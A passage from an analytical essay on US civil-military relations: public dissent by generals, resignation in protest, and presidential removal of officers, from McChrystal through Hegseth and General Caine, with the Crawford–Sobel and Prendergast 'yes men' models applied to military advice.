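A Brookings Institution commentary defended him, arguing that the narrower plan could not stabilize the country and that it would have "verged on professional malpractice" for him to pretend otherwise. This defense would be strong if his only choices had been to endorse or reject Biden's plan, but he could also have said that he was giving the president his advice in private and would not discuss it in London.

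Gates made that point four days later, without naming McChrystal. He told an Army audience that everybody in the deliberations, civilian or military, should advise the president "candidly, but privately" (Kruzel, *Gates*, 2009). By then Obama had met McChrystal aboard Air Force One in Copenhagen, a meeting Hastings describes as a terse reprimand.

McChrystal's opinions would have been much easier to defend if the Senate had summoned him to give them. On the day of his London speech, Senator John McCain was pushing a proposal to demand that McChrystal testify about the war. It failed 59 to 40, on party lines. If it had passed, McChrystal might have said almost the same words to a committee, and the White House would have had to blame the Senate for asking. In London he was answering a member of the public, who had no authority over him. The president had not yet decided, which made McChrystal's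 offense milder than Singlaub's in one respect. But a general who publicly rejects an option the president is still considering makes it harder for the president to choose that option. McChrystal's answer falls between volunteering a view and campaigning for one, and a rebuke was about the right response.

### The Rolling Stone article, 2010

McChrystal lost his command the following June over remarks by him and his staff that were hardly dissent. Michael Hastings, a reporter for *Rolling Stone*, had spent time with them over about a month. He described them preparing for a speech in Paris, with the London trouble in mind. McChrystal imagined being asked about the vice president and joked, "Who's that?" An adviser suggested "Bite Me". One aide called the national security adviser, James Jones, a "clown". Unnamed sources said McChrystal had found Obama "uncomfortable and intimidated" in a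 room of senior officers.

The magazine published the article online on June 22, 2010, and Obama accepted McChrystal's resignation the next day. In *Remarks on the Resignation of General Stanley A. McChrystal*, Obama (2010) said that he and McChrystal fully agreed on strategy and that the general had "carried out my orders faithfully", but that the conduct described in the article "undermines the civilian control of the military". Obama said he welcomed debate among his team but would not tolerate division. McChrystal issued a statement supporting the president's policy (Carden, 2010, *McChrystal Statement Expresses Support for Policy*).

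The problem in McChrystal's case was contempt, or at least a staff that felt free to show it in front of a reporter, rather than policy dissent. By Obama's account, McChrystal had not opposed or failed to carry out any decision. *The General and the President* (2010), a commentary from RSIS in Singapore, cautioned that the grounds for his removal differed from those in MacArthur's case, despite the popular comparison.

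Article 88, the military law against contempt toward officials, covered little of what General Stanley McChrystal's staff reportedly said in the 2010 Rolling Stone profile. Of the Americans the staff reportedly mocked or belittled, only Obama and Biden held offices listed in Article 88. The list does not include Jones's post, the diplomats' posts or individual senators. Most of the worst remarks also came from aides, some of them civilians, and Article 88 applies only to commissioned officers.

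The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of Army Inspector General Agency Report of Investigation (Case 10-024)* (2011) examined ten passages of the article. Investigators checked the conduct against Article 88, Article 133 on conduct unbecoming an officer, and ethics and Army rules, and found too little evidence to establish any violation. They believed that McChrystal had made the "Who's that?" joke and that someone had replied, possibly using the words "bite me", but they could not identify who had replied. For several other remarks, they found no witness who admitted making or hearing them.

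The Pentagon's finding did not fully exonerate McChrystal. He declined to testify again, and Hastings and his editor declined to be interviewed. *Rolling Stone* stood by the story and noted that McChrystal had first responded by apologizing, according to NPR's *Pentagon Clears McCrystal Of Any Wrongdoing Described In Magazine Article* (2011). But the finding did not make his removal improper either, because a president can lose confidence in a commander's judgment without proof that would satisfy a court-martial. Garamone's *Judgment, civilian control of military key to Obama's decision to accept resignation* (2010) reports that Gates said judgment and civilian control were at the heart of Obama's decision.

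### An arranged question and an ultimatum

The four questions work less well when an officer can control how the answers look.

Suppose a senator calls a combatant commander the night before a hearing to say she will ask whether he has enough troops. He thinks he doesn't, and says so at the hearing. The senator arranged the exchange, but the commander did nothing wrong, because she chose the subject and the advance notice let him check his figures.

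If an officer's aide calls the office of a member of Congress and suggests a question for the member to ask the officer, the officer has chosen the time and the audience. He is therefore volunteering a view, even if his answer is honest. A service chief who has informed the defense secretary can do this lawfully, but a combatant commander cannot. A chief who hides the arrangement from the secretary loses the protection of the law.

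A reasonable test is whether the officer would be willing to tell the secretary beforehand about a call with a senator. If so, the administration can prepare its reply, and Congress still hears the officer's answer. If the plan depends on surprise, the officer is campaigning. Outsiders can rarely apply this test because neither the officer nor the senator has much reason to reveal who called whom.

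A warning that leaves the president no choice is harder to judge, because it may be true. McChrystal's confidential assessment of the war reached the Pentagon in late August 2009, and parts of it soon leaked. According to Hastings, it warned of "mission failure" unless Obama sent another 40,000 troops, and White House officials thought McChrystal was trying to bully the president. Once the warning was public, Obama could not send fewer troops without appearing to accept failure.

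The wording alone does not prove that McChrystal meant to corner Obama. A commander who expects to lose has to say so, and nobody has shown that McChrystal leaked the document. It is fairer to judge the warning by whether it was tied to a goal. A general who says "This strategy will fail without 40,000 more troops" leaves a president free to pick a more modest strategy, provided the general also explains honestly what that strategy could achieve. Military leaders told the Los Angeles Times that they would consider a more limited mission if the overall goal was less ambitious. Obama needed to be offered that choice, ideally before the press reported it.

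Three unnamed officers in Washington and Kabul made the warning sound more like an ultimatum. In a report carried by the Long War Journal (2009) in September 2009, they said that the McChrystal they knew would resign before he stood behind a faltering policy. McChrystal had not said this publicly. If he had sent the officers to say it, he was using his popularity to pressure the president, which is campaigning even though the decision was still open. If they spoke without his knowledge, they still did him a disservice, because Obama then had to wonder whether his commander's advice came with a threat to resign.

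## Resignation in protest and public criticism

American generals almost never resign in protest. The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice* (2020) found that no active-duty general or admiral had resigned on principle in the previous twenty years. In 2009, however, officers said that General McChrystal would resign before he stood behind a faltering policy.

One practical reason is that an officer who resigns a commission normally gives up the pension, so a general who wants to leave asks to retire instead. "Resigning in protest" therefore usually means leaving early, whether by resigning or retiring, and announcing that a policy is the reason. A general can also retire early without explaining why, or retire on schedule and criticize the policy afterward. Some resignations are effectively dismissals, as McChrystal's probably was in 2010.

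The Strategy Bridge argues that a public resignation is valuable because it can influence what happens next, while an early retirement can only atone for what has already gone wrong. Opponents dislike public resignations largely because of this influence.

### The 2014 argument over General Dempsey

In September 2014 General Martin Dempsey, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he would, if necessary, recommend that American personnel accompany Iraqi troops in ground attacks on the Islamic State. President Obama wanted to keep US forces out of ground fighting in Iraq. Commentators soon urged Dempsey to resign. Gary Anderson, a retired Marine colonel, thought that "the threat of a resignation itself might cause the president to reconsider", according to Outside the Beltway's *When Should Generals Resign in Protest?*.

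Peter Feaver replied in *Foreign Policy* on October 7, in an essay that the National Defense University now assigns to new generals and admirals. He counts threatening to resign and resigning in protest as shirking, because both are attempts to "coerce" civilians into doing what the military prefers. He expects that if the practice spread, presidents would choose generals for their pliancy instead of their ability. He also asks partisans whether they would welcome a general's resignation over a policy they themselves had recommended.

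Feaver thinks officers have enough alternatives to resigning in protest. They can advise in private and answer Congress when asked, and can correct the record in either setting if a president seriously misstates their advice. He says Dempsey properly did this in 2013, after Obama mischaracterized his advice on the consequences of delaying strikes on Syria's chemical weapons. Feaver would also let an officer retire quietly over a lawful policy, for example because she doubts that women can serve effectively in special operations units and does not want to be responsible for making the policy work. He would not accept a retirement that came with a letter to the editor calling the president a warmonger, just before the officer's unit deployed.

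Feaver makes an exception for illegal orders, which an officer should resist up to the point of resigning publicly. But in his view the officer does not get to decide what is illegal. His example is the internment of Japanese Americans during World War II, which the Supreme Court upheld. General George Marshall could have advised against it, but he could not have refused to carry it out just because he read the Constitution differently from the Court.

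James Dubik, a retired Army lieutenant general who had helped build up Iraq's forces during the surge, answered a week later. He argued that generals remain moral agents and share responsibility for the lives they use in war. Resignation can therefore be right, but only under two conditions:

- The policy must be illegal or immoral, and not just one the officer argued against. Dubik counts a war as immoral when leaders waste lives in avoidable ways, such as through "manifestly inept" strategies or campaigns with no reasonable chance of success.
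- The officer must resign privately. Going public turns a matter of principle into a political contest over who is in charge.

Dubik did not think Dempsey's situation met the test.

On October 24 Feaver called the first condition a loophole, because an officer can describe almost any disputed decision as a waste of lives. Someone could have said this about canceling the F-22 fighter, invading North Africa in 1942 or ordering the 2007 surge in Iraq. Dubik's word "manifestly" is supposed to exclude ordinary disagreements, but the officer who applies the test already thinks the policy is inept.

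The second condition causes a different problem. Dubik says a private resignation helps the government recognize that a policy is failing. But the president should already have heard the general's objection. He learns from a private resignation how strongly the general objects, but he loses an experienced adviser. The resignation puts real pressure on him only if the public might find out, which Dubik wants to avoid.

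Feaver's rule is hard on the officer, who may have to keep sending people into battles she considers pointless. General Mark Milley accepted that burden in 2021, when senators asked why he had not resigned over Afghanistan. He said that resigning just because a president rejected an officer's advice would be an act of "political defiance", and he noted that his father could not resign at Iwo Jima. His point about his father goes further than Feaver does, since it also counts against quiet retirement, which is not open to a private either.

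The debate later moved to the journal *Armed Forces & Society*. *Taking a "Pro" Position on Principled Resignation* adds that any organization runs significant risks when its senior officials stay silent about serious wrongs. Those risks are a good reason to speak up, but less clearly a reason to resign. *On Resignation* argues that resignations by the most senior officers (the Joint Chiefs, combatant commanders and commanders of major wars) would politicize the military and probably fail to change the policy. Feaver (2017) likewise says in *Resign in Protest?* that advocates exaggerate the benefits of resignation.

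Opponents of resignation in protest claim both that it coerces presidents and that it rarely changes anything. These claims can both be true if threatening to resign before a decision is more effective than resigning afterward. But in that case, the argument against threats is much stronger than the argument against resigning after the decision.

### Golby's alternative

In *Beyond the Resignation Debate*, James Golby (2015), then an Army major on the Joint Staff, argues that scholars do harm when they treat resignation as a real option, because they make politically motivated threats more believable to civilian leaders. He reports that the share of veterans who agreed that a senior officer should resign in protest over an "unwise" order rose from 27 percent in 1999 to 59 percent in 2014. The figures don't show what caused the change, and the scholarly debate probably had little direct effect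 because few veterans would have read it.

Golby's best example is General Harold K. Johnson, the Army chief of staff who considered resigning over Vietnam. Dubik thinks Johnson would have been justified if he had left quietly, but not if he had held the press conference he was allegedly planning. Golby doubts that Johnson could have left quietly during a controversial war, because his staff would have leaked and the president's opponents in Congress would have demanded an explanation. Golby also cites evidence that Johnson never fully explained his reservations to the president or the defense secretary, and McMaster's finding that Johnson deliberately misled members of Congress. If this is right, Johnson considered the most drastic form of dissent before trying the ordinary ones.

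Golby also rejects Don Snider's attempt to base resignation on the standards of the military profession instead of one officer's conscience. In *Should General Dempsey Resign?* (2014), Snider asked when the profession's leaders may dissent publicly, including by resigning. Golby replies that if the whole profession judges an order immoral, every officer should refuse it, and a single quiet resignation makes no sense.

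He recommends that officers concentrate on the advice they give before a decision, and he draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, to divide up the questions involved. In his scheme, officers are the experts on whether an operation is feasible, what it requires, what it will probably cost and how long it will take. They share responsibility with civilians for questions such as alliances, escalation and what the country gives up elsewhere. Civilians alone judge the aims, the national interest and how much risk to accept.

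Under this scheme, a general may tell the president, a senator or a public audience that 20,000 troops cannot hold a province, but she may not say, even in private, that the province isn't worth holding. She should give both branches the same information, explain her assumptions and admit what she doesn't know. Golby would replace "best military advice" with "considered military assessment" to make the uncertainty clearer. He also thinks Colin Powell broke the rule by publishing articles, while in uniform, on when civilians should use force.

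Golby's rule would have allowed General Shinseki's estimate for Iraq, but it fits less well with the promise nominees make to the Senate, which covers "personal views" of any kind. Admiral Mullen's statement in 2010 that letting gay people serve openly was "the right thing to do" was a judgment about values, which Golby's framework leaves to civilians, but senators clearly wanted to hear it. The framework also includes no further recourse for an officer whose good advice has been rejected. Like Feaver, Golby says she should neither resign nor disobey.

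### General Fogleman's early retirement, 1997

On July 28, 1997, General Ronald Fogleman asked to retire as Air Force chief of staff a year before his term ended. Most of the press called it a resignation in protest.

A terrorist bomb had killed 19 airmen the year before at Khobar Towers, an Air Force housing complex in Saudi Arabia. Defense Secretary William Cohen was preparing to block the promotion of Brigadier General Terryl Schwalier, who had commanded the unit there. After three investigations, Fogleman had concluded that Schwalier had done everything a commander could be expected to do. He thought punishing Schwalier would teach other commanders to put protecting their forces ahead of their missions.

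Richard Kohn, who interviewed Fogleman that December, disputes the press's version in *The Early Retirement of Gen Ronald R. Fogleman*. He points out that a general resigning in protest would have waited for Cohen's decision and then publicly given it as the reason. Fogleman left before the decision, with a short statement that he "may be out of step with the times" and did not want to seem "a divisive force". He told Kohn that people had begun to see the matter as a test of the secretary's power over a service chief. He hoped his departure would let Cohen decide it on the facts. Cohen canceled the promotion three days later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fogleman’s Farewell*.

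Schwalier's case was the last of several grievances for Fogleman, who had been thinking about leaving early for at least a year and a half. He disagreed with a 1997 defense review that cut F-22 purchases, and the way the Pentagon had reached the decision disgusted him. Before the review, an Army general had brought him a message that the Chairman wanted to stay close to the status quo and did not need "any Billy Mitchells", a reference to the air power advocate whom the Army court-martialed in 1925 for attacking his superiors. Fogleman had also been reading McMaster's book on Vietnam, and he thought he saw "the same sickness", on a smaller scale, in the Joint Chiefs of his own day.

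Feaver says Fogleman stepped down because he believed his civilian bosses had lost confidence in his judgment and deserved a chief they trusted more. Fogleman did say something like that, but he also told Kohn that he had "lost respect and confidence" in the leaders above him. An officer makes the secretary's job easier by leaving when the secretary no longer trusts him, but leaving because he distrusts the secretary is much closer to protest. Fogleman's resignation stayed within what Feaver considers acceptable mostly because he said almost nothing in public until the interview appeared in 2001.

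Fogleman's silence did not keep his retirement private. Reports that he would resign over Schwalier had circulated for weeks, and journalists supplied the explanation he would not give. He was about as discreet as a service chief can be in peacetime, and people still took his departure for a protest. This is good evidence for Golby's doubts about quiet resignation.

### The retired generals who criticized Rumsfeld, 2006

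In the spring of 2006, about half a dozen retired generals publicly called for Donald Rumsfeld to step down. They included John Batiste, who had commanded an Army division in Iraq, and Gregory Newbold, a Marine who had been the Joint Staff's director of operations before the war. Newbold wrote in *Time* that he had retired partly because he opposed the push to invade, and that he regretted not challenging it more openly.

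They had no orders left to carry out, so none of them was resisting one. Feaver complains that they did not offer a better strategy. He writes that their criticisms were out of date by the time they made them, and that their recommendations largely matched what the administration was already doing. Bush later rejected the conventional wisdom behind that approach and ordered the surge. Feaver's criticism of their strategic advice is fair, but they mainly wanted a different defense secretary, and they could be right about that without having a better strategy for the war.

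The retired generals' timing is harder to defend. A general who keeps quiet in uniform and attacks the secretary soon after retiring gives civilian leaders reason to wonder what criticism their current generals are withholding. The campaign may also have delayed Rumsfeld's removal. Bush wrote in his memoir that he was unwilling to let retired officers bully him into removing a civilian secretary, and he kept Rumsfeld until after the elections that November.

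Presidents worry about such critics because the public trusts the military. In survey experiments by Golby, Feaver and Kyle Dropp, learning that senior officers opposed an operation reduced people's support for it more than learning that officers endorsed it increased their support. The experiments measured reactions to officers' stated opinions. A resignation during a real war might have a larger effect, or it might draw little notice amid the partisan argument around it.

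The effect of a general's protest probably also depends on the audience's politics. Golby reports that 94 percent of Republicans had "quite a lot" or "a great deal" of confidence in the military, compared with 61 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of elite Democrats. Given those figures, Republicans would be the most likely to trust a protesting general, so the protest might rally a Democratic president's opponents more than it persuaded his supporters. It could do more damage to a Republican president, if his own voters believed the general over him.

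### Hegseth's invitation to resign and Admiral Holsey's departure

On September 30, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth addressed hundreds of generals and admirals he had summoned to Quantico, Virginia. He announced stricter fitness and grooming standards, an end to diversity programs and looser rules of engagement. He said that officers whose hearts sank at his words should "do the honorable thing and resign".

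A defense secretary can reasonably expect commanders to carry out lawful policies or make way for people who will. But Hegseth's test was how officers felt about the policies, and the professional norm has always allowed an officer to dislike a policy and carry it out well. By Hegseth's test, General Amos should have left instead of carrying out the repeal of the ban on openly gay troops, which he disliked but implemented well.

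Feaver feared that if generals resigned in protest, presidents would fill the top ranks with pliant officers. If officers who disagree accept the speech's invitation to leave, the secretary gets more agreeable generals without anyone having protested. An officer who thinks the new rules of engagement are dangerous is most useful to the secretary if she stays and says so.

Sixteen days later, Hegseth announced that Admiral Alvin Holsey, the head of Southern Command, would retire at the end of the year. Holsey had held the post for less than a year, while such commands usually last about three. His command covered the Caribbean, where the military had begun destroying boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. Holsey gave no reason for leaving in his statement, and he gave up the command on December 12, 2025.

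All the information about Holsey's motives comes from press reports that relied on unnamed officials. *The New York Times* reported in October that Holsey had raised concerns about the boat strikes. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December that Hegseth had asked him to step down after months of friction. Both reports could be true. But if Hegseth asked him to leave, his departure was closer to a dismissal than a resignation, and people who praise him for resigning on principle are praising a decision he may not have made.

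Holsey's case also shows a drawback of Dubik's privacy rule. If he thought the strikes were unlawful, Congress would need to know that, and it cannot learn it from an unexplained retirement. Congress can still summon a retired officer and ask.

### Senator Kelly and the speech of retired officers

Retired officers disagree about how much they should say about politics. In 2016, after several retired generals had appeared at the party conventions, Dempsey wrote to *The Washington Post* that military leaders do not belong there, and he urged his fellow generals and admirals to keep their politics private. Eric Olson, a retired admiral, replied in "Don't Box Retired Generals Out of Politics". Both pieces are on the National Defense University's reading list. They discuss what retired officers ought to do, and neither suggests that the Pentagon should punish anyone.

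The Pentagon has some legal power over career officers who retire with a pension, because they remain subject to the military code, including, at least on paper, its article on contempt. In the winter of 2025–26, Hegseth tried to use the government's power over retirees against a sitting senator.

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, is a retired Navy captain. In November 2025 he and five other Democratic lawmakers made a video telling troops not to follow unlawful orders. Hegseth responded with a letter of censure, in which he asked the Navy to consider reducing Kelly's retirement rank and pay and warned that Kelly could be prosecuted if he continued. According to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026), Hegseth also objected in the letter to Kelly's criticism of National Guard deployments and the boat strikes, and to his complaint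 that the Pentagon's leaders were firing admirals and generals and surrounding themselves with "yes men".

Kelly sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on January 12, 2026. Hegseth's lawyers relied on the doctrine that service members have weaker free-speech rights because armed forces need obedience and discipline (*Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth*, 2026). The leading case is *Parker v. Levy*, in which the Supreme Court in 1974 upheld the conviction of an Army doctor who had urged soldiers to refuse to go to Vietnam. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group that filed a brief for Kelly, argues that the *Parker* rule depends on active-duty service in the chain of command. On this view, a retiree may be subject to military courts and still keep a civilian's right to criticize the government.

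On February 12, Judge Richard Leon, a George W. Bush appointee, agreed with Kelly and issued a preliminary injunction blocking the punishment. He wrote that "no court has ever extended those principles to retired service members", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?*. Christopher Burne, a retired lieutenant general who was once the Air Force's top lawyer, told the magazine that the case would be novel. States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth* reports that forty-one former military leaders, including former secretaries of the Army and Navy, had joined a brief supporting Kelly.

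Hegseth responded online that "Sedition is sedition, 'Captain'", and the government filed a notice of appeal on February 24, according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment* (2026). A three-judge panel heard the case on May 7. At the hearing, Hegseth's claim that he may punish retirees for speech he considers "prejudicial to good order and discipline" met stiff resistance, according to Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026) reports that two of the judges seemed likely to side with Kelly and the third appeared sympathetic to the government.

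The grounds on which Kelly wins or loses matter to other retirees. Judge Leon's opinion rested on the free-speech rights that Kelly shares with what the judge called "millions of military retirees". Kelly also argued that he is protected by the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which shields lawmakers' legislative speech. A ruling based on that clause would not protect a retired colonel who writes a newspaper column.

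Retired officers' right to speak also affects the argument about resignation. Feaver's advice that officers carry out a bad policy or retire quietly rests partly on their freedom to criticize it later, when they no longer have a command they could misuse. If speaking after retirement could cost them their rank and pension, they have more reason to speak while still in uniform, or never to speak at all.

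## Dismissal, selection and softened advice

A president can reduce the unwelcome advice he hears without ordering any officer to keep quiet. He chooses his senior advisers and can remove them, and the officers who remain notice who kept their jobs. Choosing and removing advisers this way is lawful and sometimes sensible. The effect on advice depends largely on whether officers think the president wants advisers who share his goals or advisers who share his opinion of how a war will go. Economists have modeled both situations, with very different results.

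### When the adviser wants something different

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker, wants a somewhat different decision, and cannot prove what she says. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of a presidential adviser who favors intervention. She tells the president that this particular conflict is very serious, rather than that she likes intervening.

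Suppose a mission could need any number of troops from 0 to 100,000, all equally likely, and only the general knows the number. The president wants to send exactly that many. The general always wants 5,000 more, and the president knows this. In the model's units, the unknown state is uniform on 0 to 1 and the adviser's bias is 0.05.

If the president believed every number the general gave him, she would add 5,000 to it. He would expect this and subtract 5,000, so she would add more, and exact numbers would stop meaning anything. But she can still credibly tell him which of a few broad ranges the number falls in. With this bias, there can be at most three:

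- low, below about 13,000, after which the president sends the midpoint of the range, about 7,000
- medium, from about 13,000 to 47,000, after which he sends 30,000
- high, above about 47,000, after which he sends about 73,000

The general has no reason to lie about the range. If the mission needs exactly 13,333 troops, she would like 18,333. That is halfway between the 6,667 she gets by saying "low" and the 30,000 she gets by saying "medium", so she has no preference between them. If the mission needs fewer, she prefers to say "low", and if it needs slightly more, she prefers to say "medium". By the same reasoning, the upper boundary is 46,667.

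A fourth range won't fit. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, derive that each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 20,000 troops here. With three ranges, the second must be 20,000 wider than the lowest and the third 40,000 wider. These differences take up 60,000 of the 100,000, and the remaining 40,000 divides equally among the three, so the lowest range is 13,333 wide. A fourth range would have to be 60,000 wider than the lowest, which would raise the total of the differences to 120,000, more than the 100,000 available.

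The table applies the same rule to other generals. The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the number the president sends and the number the mission needs.

| Extra troops the general wants | Ranges she can convey | Boundaries | President's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact number | None needed | 0 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 4,000; 16,000; 36,000; 64,000 | 8,100 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 13,300; 46,700 | 12,600 |
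| 10,000 | 2 | 30,000 | 17,600 |
| 30,000 | 1 | None possible | 28,900 |

The general loses from this too. With three ranges, the president's choice is typically about 13,600 troops away from what she wants. If he could trust her exact figure, his choice would always be only 5,000 short. She would therefore be better off if she could commit in advance to telling the truth. A long reputation for accuracy, or a profession that looks down on officers who exaggerate, may partly commit her to this.

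Real advisers probably do better than the model predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on laboratory versions of the game, in which people reveal less as their interests diverge but often still reveal more than the theory predicts. The model also covers only claims that the president cannot check, whereas an inspector can verify a general's report of how many of her vehicles work.

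This model provides the best argument for letting presidents choose their own generals. Crawford and Sobel proved that, if the two sides settle on the most informative way of communicating, the decision-maker does better as the adviser's preferences get closer to his. Without silencing anyone, a president who replaces a general who wants 5,000 extra troops with one who wants 2,000 extra can learn which of five ranges the number is in, instead of which of three.

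But choosing a like-minded general does not help a president who has stopped listening. The model always allows an outcome in which the president ignores whatever the general says, so she has no reason to say anything useful.

### When the boss rewards agreement

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) considers a different problem, in which a boss has to use his own judgment to evaluate a subordinate's work. In the basic model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, the boss has a rough estimate of something and employs a subordinate to produce a better one. Her estimate becomes more accurate if she works harder, so he wants to encourage effort. If nobody will ever learn the true answer, he can only compare her estimate with his and reward her when the two are close.

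This works as long as she doesn't know what he thinks. His estimate is roughly right, so her best way to get close to it is then to get the answer right. Once she can find out his opinion, she does better by moving her report toward it.

In the earlier example of the province, suppose the president believes that 20,000 troops are enough and the general concludes from her analysis that 60,000 are needed. If she gives the two figures equal weight, she reports 40,000. If she knows his figure exactly and cares only about matching it, she reports 20,000, and he may mistake his own opinion, repeated back to him, for independent confirmation.

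A general can soften his advice without being a coward. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) attributes yes men to the way organizations evaluate people, not to a character flaw. A boss who hears an answer far from his own may doubt the subordinate's competence. The habit is hard to break because the doubt is sometimes justified.

Even if the general wants just what the president wants, a stable province at the lowest cost, she may still report 20,000 to protect her career. A president may improve the advice he gets by removing officers who resist his goals, but he will make it worse by removing officers for unwelcome estimates. Other officers can find it hard to tell which he is doing.

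Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in exchange for more honesty. A fixed term of office gives a general some of the same protection, but the Chairman's term protects only weakly because the president can end it at any time. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can produce both effort and truthful reports. That may work for a company, but no contract spells out what a general earns for each forecast.

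A boss in Prendergast's model should also hide his opinion until the subordinate has reported. Overcoming Bias points out that real bosses with yes-men usually give their opinion first, and suggests that they do so to show dominance or to look right to their own bosses. Robert Kennedy wrote that President Kennedy stayed away from some meetings during the Cuban missile crisis so that his advisers would speak more freely. A president who has already told the public what he thinks of a war can no longer hide his opinion from his advisers.

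### The officers removed since 2025

President Trump fired General CQ Brown, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on February 21, 2025, less than halfway through Brown's term. Trump gave no explanation, according to *US fires senior army general over alleged leaks* (Agence France-Presse, in Al-Monitor, 2026). Officers could guess at a reason, because Pete Hegseth had said in a podcast interview before he became defense secretary that the Chairman had to go, along with any general involved in diversity programs.

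That same evening, Hegseth announced that he was replacing Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the Navy's top officer; General James Slife, the vice chief of the Air Force; and the top military lawyers, who advise commanders on which orders are lawful. He later said he removed the lawyers because he did not think they were well suited to the job and did not want them to be roadblocks to a commander in chief's orders. Of all the removals, the administration came closest with this one to admitting that it expected advice it would not like.

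Al-Monitor lists several other senior officers whom the administration pushed out, including the heads of the Army and the Coast Guard, the general who ran the National Security Agency, and a Navy admiral assigned to NATO. The Pentagon said it had lost confidence in the NATO admiral's ability to lead, but it gave no reason for removing the head of the National Security Agency.

Two lieutenant generals on the Joint Staff, Doug Sims and Joe McGee, retired early under pressure in 2025. Sources in *Balancing act*, a CNN report by Bertrand, Cohen and Britzky from late February 2026, said Hegseth had accused them of leaking against him and of being insufficiently aligned with his agenda. Leaking secrets is a good reason to remove an officer, but "insufficiently aligned" could mean anything from stalling on orders to raising awkward points in meetings.

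In September 2026 Hegseth said that the military had cut its number of generals and admirals by 20 percent, according to Al-Monitor. He said the aim was "accountability" and suggested that the cuts had targeted officers who did not support his effort to refocus the military on fighting wars. The 20 percent may include posts left empty when officers retired, so it does not show how many were dismissed.

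Hegseth defends the removals by saying the president is simply choosing the leaders he wants. The law allows this, and Truman's removal of MacArthur and Obama's of McChrystal are precedents. Crawford and Sobel's result also supports him if the new officers differ from the old ones mainly in their aims. A recently retired senior officer who had worked with General Dan Caine, Brown's successor, told CNN that Caine and the service leaders were unhappy about the removals but that Caine understood they were "fair" under civilian control. Democratic lawmakers worry that the removals will politicize a traditionally neutral military.

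The defense is weakest where the administration gave no reason for a dismissal. An officer deciding whether to object to a plan needs some idea of why others were dismissed. If she knows that a colleague defied an order, she can object freely and then obey. Without an explanation, she has reason to avoid everything the colleague might have done, including things the president would not have minded. Better explanations would have had little downside for the administration and would have helped it hear useful objections.

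### General Caine's advice on Iran

Caine's appointment was unusual. He had retired as a lieutenant general in December 2024. By law, a Chairman must have served as vice chairman, a service chief or a combatant commander, unless the president waives the requirement. Caine had held none of these posts, and 38 four-star officers were eligible. Trump has said that in 2018 Caine wore a MAGA hat and told Trump he loved him. Caine told senators this never happened.

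None of this shows that Caine would be pliant. The retired officer who spoke to CNN said Caine was not the type to put loyalty to Trump above his oath.

But Caine had seen what happened to General Mark Milley, who often clashed with Trump in the first term. Milley's portrait came down from a Pentagon wall on the first day of the second term, and days later Hegseth revoked his security detail on Trump's orders. Sources told Bertrand and colleagues that Caine wanted to avoid what he saw as Milley's mistakes and keep his influence. He was more reserved around Trump and avoided weighing in too directly on decisions. If the sources are right, Caine changed his behavior in response to Milley's treatment without being told to.

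*The Washington Post* reported in February 2026, as Trump considered attacking Iran, that Caine had warned the White House about the risks. Caine advised that the United States lacked the munitions and allied support for an extended, large-scale campaign, according to the Post's later summary in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Military leaders warn Hegseth against extending Iran war operations* (2026). Raw Story's *Top general's 'rankling' of Trump proves insiders now fear the nation is in peril* quotes Fred Kaplan of *Slate*, who wrote that Caine said this at a meeting with many top officials present.

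On February 23, Trump called the reports of Caine's reluctance "100 percent incorrect", according to Newser's *Trump Denies Reports Top General Is 'Reluctant' on Iran* (2026), and wrote that in Caine's opinion a war with Iran would be "something easily won". The two accounts are partly compatible, because Caine may have expected the first weeks to go well and still have worried about a long war. But if the Post is right, Trump told the public only the encouraging part of the advice.

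In a longer account published that same week, CNN reported that Caine had been vocal inside the Pentagon about the scale and complexity of an attack and the potential for American casualties. One source, comparing those discussions with Caine's conversations at the White House, said, "He's definitely pulling punches." The remark dates from before the war, so it does not describe the advice Caine gave after the war began.

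The Joint Staff's spokesman, Joe Holstead, said that Caine "never 'pulls punches'" on options that could put troops in danger, and that he confidentially gives leaders the full range of options with the risks of each. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, said that any suggestion that Caine was offering his personal or political opinion was "completely false". These statements seem inconsistent with Trump's post, which had just told the public that Caine's opinion was that a win would be easy. An adviser who only lays out options and risks would not normally make that prediction.

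The accusation that Caine softened his advice rests on one anonymous source who believed he had heard or knew about both sets of conversations. There are innocent explanations. A Chairman goes into more detail with planners than with a president, and Caine's supporters say he is right not to push a preferred policy. Their argument is a good defense of his silence on whether to attack, but it would be a poor one if he had given the president a lower casualty estimate than he gave the service chiefs, which CNN did not report.

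Other details in the account are mixed evidence of Caine's candor. In a Situation Room meeting that ran three times as long as planned, he could not predict what would follow if the United States overthrew Iran's government. He may have been evasive, but he was more likely being honest, since nobody could have known. CNN's sources also said he recommended winding down the 2025 campaign against the Houthis in Yemen shortly before Trump announced a ceasefire. One of them said that in September he hand-delivered memos to Hegseth and the Pentagon's policy chief disagreeing with their draft defense strategy, partly because he thought it underplayed the threat from China.

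But Caine stayed largely quiet that fall in a tense meeting between Hegseth and Admiral Holsey about the boat strikes. He later praised Holsey warmly at the admiral's retirement ceremony, when it was too late to affect the decision. Some officials took the praise as a subtle protest.

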